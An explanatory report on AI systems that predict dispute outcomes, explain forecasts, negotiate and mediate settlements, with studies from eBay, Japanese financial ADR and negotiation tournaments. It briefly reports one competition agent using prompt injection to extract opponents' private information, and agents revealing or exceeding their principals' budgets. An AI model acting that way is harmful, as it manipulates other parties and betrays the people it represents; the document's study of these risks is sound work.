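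Each dispute had 937 features covering the claim, the item, both users' histories and their messages. To use the messages, the team trained a separate text classifier on a million other messages and gave its output to the main model.

The team's main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Suppose we randomly pick one dispute that the seller won and one that the buyer won. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives the seller a higher chance of winning the first dispute than the second. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

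| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the seller wins | 0.50 | 60% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.60 | 60% |
| Neural network | 0.62 | 61% |
| Single decision tree | 0.90 | 83% |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 86% |

Looking up similar cases was no more accurate than always predicting that the seller would win. A likely reason is that the distance between two disputes depended on all 937 features, including the many that had no effect on the result. The trees, which are built from yes-or-no questions, may also have had an advantage particular to eBay, because its arbitrators follow a written guide in the form of a decision tree.

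The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases. If the model halved every probability it gave, its AUROC would stay at 0.94, but its forecasts would be useless for calculating a walk-away value.

The strongest input, which party first escalated the dispute to eBay, gave an AUROC of 0.79 on its own. The next strongest were whether the seller had responded to the claim, who had escalated it most recently, and whether the complaint was about a missing item or a wrong one. The seller's response ranked only 192nd when the team compared each feature with the outcome separately, so it must have mattered mainly in combination with others. When the team removed features one at a time, the AUROC never fell below 0.94, so no single feature was essential.

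The model was less accurate on disputes with more appeals, scoring 96% where nobody appealed, 88% after one appeal and 80% after two. These figures imply an overall accuracy of at least 92%, which does not fit the 86% in the study's main results, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. In many of the appealed disputes, a second arbitrator had reversed the first, sometimes after seeing new information. We should not expect a model trained on rulings by eBay's staff to be sure about cases on which the staff themselves disagreed.

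Ordinary lawsuits are harder to predict. Lera and colleagues' model, which used only what was in the court record at the time of each forecast, was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. Its AUROC ranged from 0.74 for settlements to 0.81 for claimant wins. For about one document in twenty, the model gave either a win or a loss a probability above 90%, and 95% to 97% of those forecasts were correct.

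A simpler version of the model, without the text, the similar cases or the histories of judges and law firms, was right 58% of the time. The extra information helped most where the result was already fairly clear. When the two models disagreed about documents in the most predictable group, the full model was right 90% of the time. In the least predictable group, the two were right about equally often. The extra information therefore helps least in difficult cases, where a party probably needs a forecast most.

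### Learning from both sides' claims

Most eBay inputs came from the platform's own records, but many dispute services have little more than a written claim and a reply. Tamura (2026), in *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR*, tested how much a model can learn from these. The study used 10,307 cases from five Japanese bodies that handle customers' disputes with banks, insurers and securities firms. The parties settled 47.0% of them. Each record contains a short text giving the customer's claim and another giving the firm's, both averaging a little over 200 characters. Tamura left out the published case summaries to avoid leakage, because they often state the result.

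The model starts with LUKE, a language model trained on Japanese text. LUKE turns the customer's claim into one list of numbers and the firm's into another. The program joins the two lists, and a final layer of weights converts the result into an estimated chance of settlement.

Tamura then gave the same model a second task, to name the type of dispute. There were 16 types, such as insufficient explanation, excessive trading and unauthorized actions. The two tasks share most of their weights, so what the model learns about types of dispute might also help it to predict settlements. Only 3,042 cases had a type label. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the joint loss, as small as possible:

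*L* = (1/*N*) Σ [ *S*ᵢ + *λ* *m*ᵢ *T*ᵢ ]

Here *N* is the number of cases, and the sum runs over all of them. *S*ᵢ is the penalty for a poor settlement forecast in case *i*, and *T*ᵢ is the penalty for a poor guess at its type. *m*ᵢ is 1 if case *i* has a type label and 0 otherwise, so the model still learns about settlement from cases without a label. Tamura set *λ*, the weight on the second task, to 0.3 because settlement was the main goal.

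Each penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a case settled and the model gave settlement an 80% chance, *S*ᵢ is 0.22. If the model gave it only a 20% chance, *S*ᵢ is 1.61, so confident mistakes get large penalties. Suppose that in the first case the model also gave the correct type a 50% chance. *T*ᵢ is then 0.69, which becomes 0.21 after weighting, and the case contributes 0.43 in total.

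Adding the second task raised the model's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, from 0.70 to 0.73 for predicting settlement. The model was moderately good at the second task itself, with an F1 of 0.76 for four broad categories of dispute and 0.55 for the 16 types.

### Giving past cases to a language model

Tamura also tried the third method, using OpenAI's GPT-5. For each new dispute, the program searched the training records for the five cases with the most similar claims. It gave GPT-5 a prompt containing both sides' claims, followed by the five old cases with their outcomes and any type labels, and GPT-5 answered 1 if a settlement was likely and 0 if not. This method needs no training on disputes, so a service could add yesterday's cases to the collection and use them today.

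The table gives the F1 scores when all methods could use the combined records. The last column, calculated from the settlement rates, shows the score of a program that always predicts settlement. This calculation assumes that F1 treats settlement as the outcome to detect, which is usual, though Tamura does not specify it.

| Disputes | LUKE, settlement only | LUKE, both tasks | GPT-5, no past cases | GPT-5, five past cases | Always "settle" |
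|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Life insurance | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Banking | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Securities | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

GPT-5 with five past cases did best overall, but it scored 0.71 on securities disputes, where LUKE scored 0.80. Tamura suggests that the search could not find good matches because securities cases involve such varied products. GPT-5's score rose to 0.76 when the search covered only securities cases, which supports this explanation.

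If the last column rests on the right assumption, none of the methods was useful for banking disputes. About 63% of them settled, so always predicting a settlement would have beaten every model. Only 28% of insurance disputes settled, and there the models clearly learned something. Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. With no past cases in either comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.72 on securities disputes in one and 0.75 in the other. That gap is as large as the overall gain from the second task.

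Tamura gives several other reasons for caution. The records are public, so GPT-5 may have been trained on some of them and memorized the outcomes. A proper test would need cases published after its training ended. Where a record had no outcome field, a set of rules inferred the outcome from the wording. The type labels came from only two of the five bodies, and Tamura alone assigned the life insurance labels, to cases picked by keyword. The study also split its cases at random, so it did not test whether models trained on earlier disputes could predict later ones.

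A simple list of similar cases may also leave out the information that decided them. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studies appeals by sellers on a large e-commerce platform. A second reviewer could reverse the first reviewer's rejection of an appeal, and often did so after checking something the first had not, such as whether an invoice was genuine. A model trained to predict the second decision from the first reviewer's file has to guess the result of a check that nobody had yet made. The same problem would arise with the roof if the arbitrator had inspected the drain but the file contained only the parties' letters.

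Du and colleagues' system extracts from each past case the evidence, the checks that reviewers made, what each check implied and the final decision. For a new appeal, it finds similar cases, lists the checks that resolved them and identifies any that are missing from the new appeal. If an important check is missing, the system can request a document instead of guessing. A language model alone matched the human experts' decisions in 70.8% of appeals. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the system modeled the checks and could request more information, and to 95.8% when it could also retrieve past cases. In live use, agreement was 96.3%. The option to request more information makes a system safer, but it also changes what the percentages mean, because the system no longer has to decide every appeal.

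### Predicting individual demands and arguments

A single forecast of who will win does not give enough detail to draft an award, because an arbitrator has to accept or reject each demand. The warehouse owner, for example, might claim $100,000 for the stock, interest since the storm and the expert's fee.

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 104 Indian disputes over car and truck insurance and 351 disputes over internet domain names. A language model first condensed each dispute into agreed facts, points of disagreement, demands and arguments. In the most detailed version, a model then labeled each argument strong or weak, named the stronger party, and accepted or rejected each demand. The models received no past cases except any that the parties had cited.

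Three models voting together correctly predicted the winner in 80% of the insurance disputes, compared with 66% for always choosing the customer. The models were much less accurate on demands and arguments. For insurance demands, the best accuracy was 63%, compared with 60% for always giving the more common answer. For insurance arguments, it was 59%, compared with 56%. The models did better on arguments about domain names, with up to 71% accuracy compared with 54%, but they favored the complainants. One model rated the complainant as the stronger party in all but two of the 351 disputes.

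Even these scores are uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models tested, also produced the answer key for demands and arguments. It read the full decisions and labeled what the judge had accepted. All three were small models from 2024, and stronger ones might do considerably better.

One case shows how a correct prediction can come with a bad explanation. A truck owner bought insurance on December 19, 2002 and reported the truck stolen on December 23. The insurer said the theft had happened on December 18, before the policy began. GPT-4o-mini sided with the owner, citing a police report that a court had accepted, and the real commission did the same. The insurer had also stated that its own employee failed to inspect the truck. The model labeled this statement strong, but explained that the admission could undermine the insurer's position, which is a reason to call it a weak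 argument for the insurer.

Across the insurance and domain name disputes, the prompt that gave the best predictions also gave the explanations least like the judges' own. Many of the prompt's explanations followed a template in which one party's arguments were stronger and the other's weaker.

### Why an influential input is not a legal reason

A classifier outputs a forecast without an explanation, so developers add tools that estimate how much each input affected the forecast. The two most common are SHAP and LIME.

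SHAP divides the credit for a forecast among its inputs. Suppose that a model gives the average owner a 50% chance. Adding only the fact that the expert's report is favorable raises the forecast to 75%. Adding only the fact that the drain-cleaning records have a gap lowers it to 45%. With both facts, the forecast is 60%. The report adds 25 points when it is added first and 15 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 20 points. The gap subtracts 5 points when it is added first and 15 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is −10. Together, the two values account for the rise from 50% to 60%. With hundreds of inputs, there are too many orders to try, so SHAP usually estimates the average or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

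LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, for example with some words deleted, and records how the forecast changes. It then fits a simple formula to those changes and reports which words had the largest effects. Tsurel and colleagues used LIME on the text classifier in the eBay study. In one dispute, LIME highlighted "incomplete" and "address" in the messages of a buyer who had admitted giving the wrong address, and the arbitrator ruled for the seller.

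That highlight would direct an arbitrator to the right passage, but it isn't a legal reason, which connects a fact to a rule that makes the fact matter. In the roof dispute, the reason might be that the contract made the owner responsible for the drains, the owner's staff let one clog, and the clog caused the leak. The owner can dispute any of those steps. A SHAP value of −10 for the cleaning records measures how much they moved the forecast, but it gives the owner no factual or legal claim to dispute.

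Many inputs also predict a result without justifying it. In the eBay data, the date the seller last changed their account information was among the features most correlated with the outcome. Buyers were more likely to lose if their first message was rude, but most forms of politeness were also associated with losing. An arbitrator could not defend a ruling based on the date of an account change or the buyer's manners. These inputs presumably stand in for something else, such as the seller's experience, but an explanation tool does not show what it is.

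Two explanation tools can also disagree about the same forecast. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP with a new method on a model that predicts diabetes. For one patient, SHAP showed that age raised the predicted risk, while the new method showed that it lowered the risk. SHAP measures how the forecast changes when an input moves away from its average value, whereas the new method measures how much knowing the input helps someone guess the forecast. Both measures are reasonable, so a party who sees only one chart may think the explanation is more certain than it is.

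Rawal and colleagues also tested how closely the passages of court judgments that the tools picked out as important to a model's predictions matched passages that people had marked. On a scale like the AUROC, SHAP scored 0.74, LIME 0.62 and random choice 0.47. SHAP's score is evidence that its explanations look sensible to people, but the model might have relied on something else. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which seems reasonable to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its result. An unfaithful explanation can make a biased or arbitrary pattern look like principled reasoning. One test of faithfulness is to hide the words that an explanation ranks highest. If the forecast barely changes, the explanation was probably wrong.

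Similar past cases look like a more promising form of explanation, since lawyers in many countries argue from precedent. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) tested whether models use precedents as judges do. The study estimated how much each training case had influenced a forecast and compared these estimates with the precedents relevant to the judge's decision, including those the judge had cited. The highest correlation was only 0.18, and models with better F1 scores did not match the judges more closely. The comparison is imperfect because judges don't cite every case that influences them, but such a low correlation gives little support for presenting a model's most influential cases as its legal argument.

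Split-Up's developers, Zeleznikow and Stranieri, accepted this separation between prediction and reasons. A neural network produced the percentage, and another part of the program built an argument for it from the facts, the statute and earlier cases. They called this argument a rationalization and defended it by saying that judges, too, may decide first and find the legal justification afterwards.

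The defense works for a party who wants to contest the outcome, because a machine's written argument can be tested the way a judge's stated reasons are on appeal, however the judge arrived at them. But it doesn't help someone check the model for bias, because that requires knowing what actually produced the 65% figure.

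## Turning a prediction into an offer

A forecast that the warehouse owner has a 60% chance of winning doesn't determine what to offer. A system built to treat both sides alike proposes $60,000, the midpoint of the $45,000 to $75,000 bargaining range. The contractor's agent, which has inferred that the owner would take as little as $45,000, offers $46,000. The owner's agent could demand $74,000. All three programs use the same forecast about the drain, but their figures differ by up to $28,000 because they serve different people.

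A claimant who sees only a figure "based on similar cases" can't tell which kind of program produced it. Anyone buying or supervising such a system should therefore ask both how accurate its forecasts are and whose result it is designed to improve.

### Choosing a single offer

The contractor's agent will rarely know the owner's minimum exactly. Suppose it thinks the minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from $25,000 to $65,000, and it can make only one offer before the hearing. If it offers *x* thousand dollars, the owner accepts with probability (*x* − 25) / 40. The contractor then saves 75 − *x* thousand compared with the average cost of a hearing. The average saving, in thousands, is

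(75 − *x*)(*x* − 25) / 40,

which is largest when *x* is 50.

| Offer | Chance that the owner accepts | Saving if the owner accepts | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46,000 | 52.5% | $29,000 | $15,225 |
| $50,000 | 62.5% | $25,000 | $15,625 |
| $60,000 | 87.5% | $15,000 | $13,125 |
| $65,000 | 100% | $10,000 | $10,000 |

At the contractor's best offer, 37.5% of these disputes go to a hearing, although both sides could have gained by settling every one. An offer of $65,000 would settle them all, but the contractor would save less. The problem is worse when both limits are private and nobody knows whether a deal is possible. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 proof by Myerson and Satterthwaite that no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal in that case without an outside subsidy.

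If the agent could learn each owner's minimum and offer $1,000 more, the average saving would rise to $29,000, nearly double the saving from the best guess. A defendant therefore has a strong incentive to find out the owner's minimum.

### Concessions and the other side's limit

Most negotiations last several rounds, so an agent also needs a rule for changing its offer. A simple rule is to move a fixed share of the remaining distance to its limit each round. Suppose the contractor opens at $30,000, has a limit of $75,000 and concedes 20% per round. Its next offers are $39,000 and $46,200. The owner opens at $100,000, has a limit of $45,000 and also concedes 20%, so its next demands are $89,000 and $80,200. After six concessions each, the offer passes the demand at around $61,000. If the owner conceded 40% per round instead, they would meet after four concessions each, at around $54,000.

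A rule this regular reveals the owner's walk-away value. The demands fell by $11,000 and then by $8,800, so each concession is 80% of the one before. If that pattern continued forever, the concessions would total $11,000 / (1 − 0.8), or $55,000, and the demands would approach $45,000. After three demands, the contractor's agent can calculate the walk-away value to the dollar and stop raising its offer at $46,000.

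People don't concede by formula, so the agent would get only a rough estimate from their demands. It could combine this estimate with the forecast minus the owner's likely costs, and with records of what similar claimants accepted. An agent for the owner can make the inference harder by varying the size and timing of its concessions. Secret bidding of the kind Cybersettle used also makes it harder.

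### Learning to bargain from past negotiations

A developer can train a policy instead of writing a concession rule. A policy is a program that chooses the next move from everything that has happened so far. *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to do this in ordinary language. Its models learned from human dialogues to divide up a set of items, choosing both what to say and which split to accept. A 2018 system by He and colleagues separated choosing a move from writing the message, which makes it easier for a developer to control the numbers in its offers.

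Online marketplaces are a richer source of training data. Bergemann and colleagues describe a study by Green and Plunkett (2022) that trained neural networks on past eBay price negotiations. The agents did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer. But even a complete history of offers, which eBay has and many dispute services lack, shows only how people answered the offers they received. If an insurer's staff never offered $46,000 on a claim like the owner's, the records can't show whether such owners would accept it.

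Simulation is one way around this. Bergemann and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 bargain with itself over the prices of goods, then trained two smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its moves. Next, each small model practiced against GPT-4.1. It tried the same negotiation eight times, and the training procedure scored each attempt as

*A* = (*R* − *R̄*) / *σ*,

where *R* is the attempt's reward, *R̄* is the average reward of the eight attempts, and *σ* is their standard deviation. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to *σ* to avoid dividing by zero.) Training makes the moves in above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

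Imitation roughly doubled the share of the gains that the small models captured, but they closed fewer deals. Practice restored the number of deals but lost some of the gains. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a deal the agent should have refused. A dispute service could easily repeat this mistake by rewarding an agent for every case it closes. The owner's agent might then learn to accept $40,000, which is worse for the owner than a hearing.

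### What tournaments between agents show

Bergemann and colleagues also ran 15,000 negotiations between five general-purpose models released in 2025. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 goods. Each side had a private price limit, and a deal could benefit both sides for only 400 of the 600 goods. The seller posted the first price, and the agents had at most ten rounds. They made binding offers through a separate command, so mentioning a price in conversation didn't count as an offer.

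OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, compared with about twice for the others, but then conceded faster than any other seller. It captured 77% of the available gains and closed 96% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, captured only 24% and closed the fewest deals. Conceding quickly therefore does not necessarily make an agent better at reaching agreement.

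The owner in the roof dispute is like a seller, because the owner gives up a claim for money. The table applies the sellers' average shares to the $30,000 bargaining range.

| Owner's agent | Contractor's agent | Owner's share of the range | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4% | $71,520 |
| o3 | o3 | 67.7% | $65,310 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 51.5% | $60,450 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | 38.2% | $56,460 |

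These figures are illustrative, because nobody has shown that the shares would be the same in a legal dispute. But in this example, changing the software alone moves the settlement by about $15,000, as much as an error of 15 percentage points in the forecast. Giving both sides the same agent doesn't guarantee an even split. When o3 negotiated with itself, the seller got about two-thirds of the gains, probably in part because it named the first price.

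Some agents also accepted deals that were worse than no deal. GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal existed. This problem seems to largely disappear with stronger models. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, at least one side accepted a loss in 22.4% of agreements between the most basic models, 0.6% of those between mid-range models and none of those between the most capable ones.

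Language models can also fail to adjust to bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four language models, three "mini" versions and one "nano", in the sale of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. It reports that people adapted to the situation and to the other side's behavior, while the models tended to open at the edges of the bargaining range whatever their leverage. This limit may not be permanent, since *piearena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents outperform trained MBAs.

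In the largest competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that then held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (such as firmness in pressing one's own interests).

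Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents also had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without agreement. These results are compatible with o3's success if the risk comes from refusing to concede rather than from opening high.

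Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the overall winner reasoned through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making offers. One of the agents best at claiming value tried to make its opponents reveal private information through prompt injection, which means writing a message that the other model may treat as an instruction. A human negotiator would probably recognize such a request as improper. If a claimant would accept $45,000, the safest way to protect that figure may be to withhold it from the claimant's agent. A separate program can store the limit and block any offer below it.

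### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how unequal software affects real people. In the trial, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who each told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, then received a budget of $100. The agents ran in four parallel markets. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees actually exchanged goods according to the results of one all-Opus market.

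For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, since the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike from an Opus seller and $38 from a Haiku seller.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Claimants would be even less likely to notice, because they usually have just one dispute and never see what another agent would have got for them.

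Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference after accounting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. In a larger follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The results pointed the same way, with the model mattering more than the instructions. A party may therefore gain more by paying for a better model than by refining a weak agent's prompt.

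Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a less even pattern in *The Automated but Risky Game*, which simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. They used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker sellers accepted prices about 7% to 14% lower, while weaker buyers paid only 1% to 2% more. The comparison covers 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and one of the weaker models was the now very old GPT-3.5.

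Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents to get the lowest price they could, but agents with generous budgets bargained less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above the list price. If the contractor's insurer tells its agent that it may spend up to $75,000, the agent may treat that limit as a target. The agents in the study also exceeded their budgets in some cases, which is another reason to have ordinary code check every offer.

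*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for unequal agents: giving everybody access to a basic service, and certifying agents so that they bargain only with others of similar ability. It describes the problem as unlikely to have an easy solution. A dispute platform could supply both sides with the same agent, but a richer party could still pay for a stronger model to advise it privately. Equal software also wouldn't change the owner's unpaid loan or the contractor's lower legal costs.

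### Neutral proposals and AI mediators

A neutral system avoids some of these problems because it doesn't bargain for anyone. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* describes a series of prompts for a language model. Starting from a summary of the dispute, the model lists the possible results at trial, estimates their probabilities, calculates their average value and proposes a settlement. In a test on 12 anonymized disputes, every proposal came within 10% of the amount the parties had agreed.

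That result is less impressive than it sounds. The writer, who runs an experimental service of this kind, had refined the prompts beforehand, and a fair test would need disputes that weren't used to refine them. In the roof dispute, "within 10%" of $60,000 means between $54,000 and $66,000, which covers 40% of the bargaining range. And since past settlements reflect bargaining power, matching them doesn't make the proposals neutral.

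A neutral system can sometimes do better than proposing the midpoint. The contractor might be able to repair the roof for $10,000 when another firm would charge the owner $20,000, so including the repair in the deal could leave both better off. Finding such trades requires information about what each side cares about. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) uses a language model for this. The model talks briefly with each side, infers that side's interests and applies them, but does not bargain. The parties have to trust it, because anyone who obtained the owner's answers could use them to offer $46,000.

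Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediation in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In the study, 164 people played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a customer who had complained about a basketball jersey. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one of 50 untrained people recruited online, and the rest had a mediator built from two versions of GPT-5. The smaller version read each message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger version wrote to the parties.

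Before bargaining, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the customer's bad review, the seller's own review of the customer, and apologies. The customer's points were fixed. On average, sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to removing the bad review, while the customer gave 57 to getting a refund and 14 to keeping the review. A full refund in exchange for removing the review would give the two sides a combined 87 points on these two issues. Refusing the refund and leaving the review up would give them 53.

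The AI mediators suggested more trades of this kind than the human mediators did, and they reduced negative emotion significantly more. The parties they helped also achieved larger joint gains, but that difference was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI would compare with a professional.

### What simulated parties leave out

Other researchers replace both parties with language models, which lets them run thousands of mediations without access to confidential records. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated over 14,000 mediations based on 330 civil disputes from a database released by China's Supreme People's Court. The parties state their positions, a mediator proposes a solution, and they discuss it for up to five rounds by default. A mediation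 succeeds if every party accepts the final proposal.

Chen and colleagues then told the parties to behave in different ways.

| Instruction | Success when one party follows it | Success when all parties follow it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| Compromise | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborate | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodate the other side | 88% | 97% |
| Avoid conflict | 54% | 37% |
| Compete | 29% | 11% |

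The order of the results is plausible, but the numbers measure how a language model acts when told to compete. A simulated owner has no loan coming due, pays no legal fees, doesn't have to live with the deal and can't be too angry to read the proposal. The results therefore don't justify telling a client that one competitive party cuts the chance of settlement from 82% to 29%.

To check realism, Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to compare 20 simulated mediations with versions that other legal experts had written from case descriptions, because recordings of the real mediations weren't available. The experts usually saw no difference in quality. The comparison therefore shows only that the simulations resemble what legal experts imagine happens in mediation.

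Simulations also tend not to test whether an agent can find out what a client wants. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) points out that existing negotiation benchmarks represent the client by a fixed description and give the agent all of it. It proposes tests in which the agent has to consult a client privately and get consent before closing a deal. In Project Swap, after a chat of about five minutes, agents ranked pairs of books as the people they represented did 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about those people, rather than because they traded badly. A claimant's preferences about risk, delay and an apology are probably harder to describe than a taste in books.

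### Forecasts that only one side sees

A party can also use a forecast to prepare for negotiation without letting an agent make offers. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as its AI Arbitrator to simulate decisions in construction disputes argued only on documents. The association suggests using the result to develop a negotiation strategy or to align the expectations of lawyers and clients. The *Resolution Simulator* product page lists an August launch for both commercial and construction cases.

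One party uploads the claims, evidence and legal authorities for both sides. The system identifies the issues, the party corrects or approves its summaries, and the system writes an analysis and a decision. No human arbitrator takes part, and the decision is not binding. The association says the system learned from the association's past cases and awards and is "neutral by design".

The simulation can be neutral only about the material it receives. If the warehouse owner writes the contractor's side, the file won't contain the contractor's private photographs of the clogged drain, and the owner may unintentionally make the contractor's argument weaker than a real opponent would. The contractor could run its own version and win. A careful user would ask a colleague who hasn't worked on the case to write the strongest argument for the other side, then run the simulation again with the disputed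 facts changed.

A simulated decision also doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Suppose the simulator predicts that the owner will win the full $100,000, and the owner treats this as certain. After subtracting hearing costs, the owner's minimum rises to $85,000. That is above the contractor's $75,000 maximum, so no settlement would satisfy both sides. An owner who still put the chance of winning at 60% would have accepted $60,000.

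Lawyers say general AI tools already have this kind of effect. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, supplies inaccurate or irrelevant case law and makes them second-guess their lawyers more often. These complaints are plausible but weak evidence, because lawyers notice the clients who argue with them more than those whom AI persuaded to settle, and they have a professional interest in clients trusting lawyers over software. Litigants also tended to overestimate their chances long before these tools were available, and some of the clients may have been right to question their lawyer's advice.

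An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask clients for their estimated chance of winning and their lowest acceptable settlement, give a random half of them access to an AI adviser, and ask both groups again. Comparing the changes in their answers would show whether the AI raised expectations, and following the cases to the end would show whether it prevented settlements.

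## Testing the system before use

Suppose a vendor tells a dispute service that its model picks the winner of building disputes 90% of the time. Before showing anyone a forecast, the service should repeat the test on its own closed disputes, because a model can reach 90% in ways that would be no help to the warehouse owner. A sound test has six steps:

1. Choose the moment at which someone will use the forecast.
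2. Remove all information that did not exist at that moment.
3. Train the model on older disputes and test it on newer ones.
4. Compare the results with simple rules and with how often human decision-makers agree.
5. Check the probabilities and work out what the errors cost in money.
6. Repeat and reword the same disputes to see whether the answer changes.

### Leakage

The owner needs a forecast when the insurer offers $45,000. At that point the file holds the contract, the claim and the contractor's reply, but may not yet include an expert's report. Developers use the term "leakage" for giving the model information in a test that dates from after the moment of prediction. Leakage makes the test score higher than the model's accuracy in real use. The expert's report would be leakage in a test of forecasts made at the first offer, but a proper input in a test of forecasts made the day before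 the hearing.

Lera and colleagues made a new forecast at every filing. They let the model use earlier rulings on motions, which the parties would have known about, but removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after that document's date.

Medvedeva and McBride argued in *Legal judgment prediction: If you are going to do it, do it right* (2023) that relatively few studies in the field predict future judgments in a strict sense. Most take their inputs from the published judgment, because courts rarely release the claim forms. The wording of a judgment can reveal its outcome. For example, a claim form might mention a two-month gap in the drain-cleaning records, but a judge who has already decided against the owner might write that the owner "failed to maintain" the drain.

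Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, have since measured the problem on 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their models received a few words describing the claim and a short summary of the facts. The language model that wrote the summaries was told to leave out the result, but human reviewers found wording that revealed it in about a quarter of the test claims. The best model, which used three-word phrases, had an F1 score of 62.3, averaged over wins, losses and other outcomes. A model trained on only the 200 phrases, out of 5,000, that looked like giveaways, such as "claimant failed to", scored 56.1, and one trained on the rest scored 61.6.

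Checking published judgments for leaks may not make them as usable as Watson and colleagues conclude. A language model chose the 200 phrases, and a law professor who labeled a sample of 30 agreed with it only 53% of the time. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, which is known from the start of a case. If the list includes some harmless phrases, it has probably missed some leaks, so the score of 61.6 may still be too high. An earlier study by Medvedeva and others, which used documents written before the European Court of Human Rights had ruled, found lower scores, although those documents may also have lacked facts that the court later relied on.

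Databases leak less visibly, because staff update fields after a decision. For example, an insurer's file might record the money set aside to pay the claim. If someone changed that figure from $60,000 to $100,000 on the day of the award, a model trained on the current value will look much more accurate than it is. The eBay study's inputs include the date of a seller's last account change, which is worth checking because a seller might change their details after losing. The developer can avoid this leakage by using the database's change log to rebuild each file as it stood on the chosen date. If there is no log, the developer should drop any field that staff can edit later.

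A language model may also have read about a case during training and recall the result, a worry Tamura had about GPT-5. Searching the web during a test adds to the risk. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that pages published after the cutoff date get past date filters because web page dates are unreliable. How much this matters for law is unclear, though *TEMPO* (2026) considers legal cases less susceptible than stock rankings or athletes' salaries. A service can avoid the question by testing on confidential files, or on rulings published after the model's training ended. Changing the names in old cases helps less, because the facts of a famous case are easy to recognize.

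### Older cases for training, newer cases for testing

Many developers split their records at random, training on most and testing on the rest. But if the same storm damaged 30 roofs, a random split puts some of those disputes in each part, and the model can learn from one neighbor's result how another's dispute will end. It can also be trained on a 2025 ruling and then tested on one from 2023.

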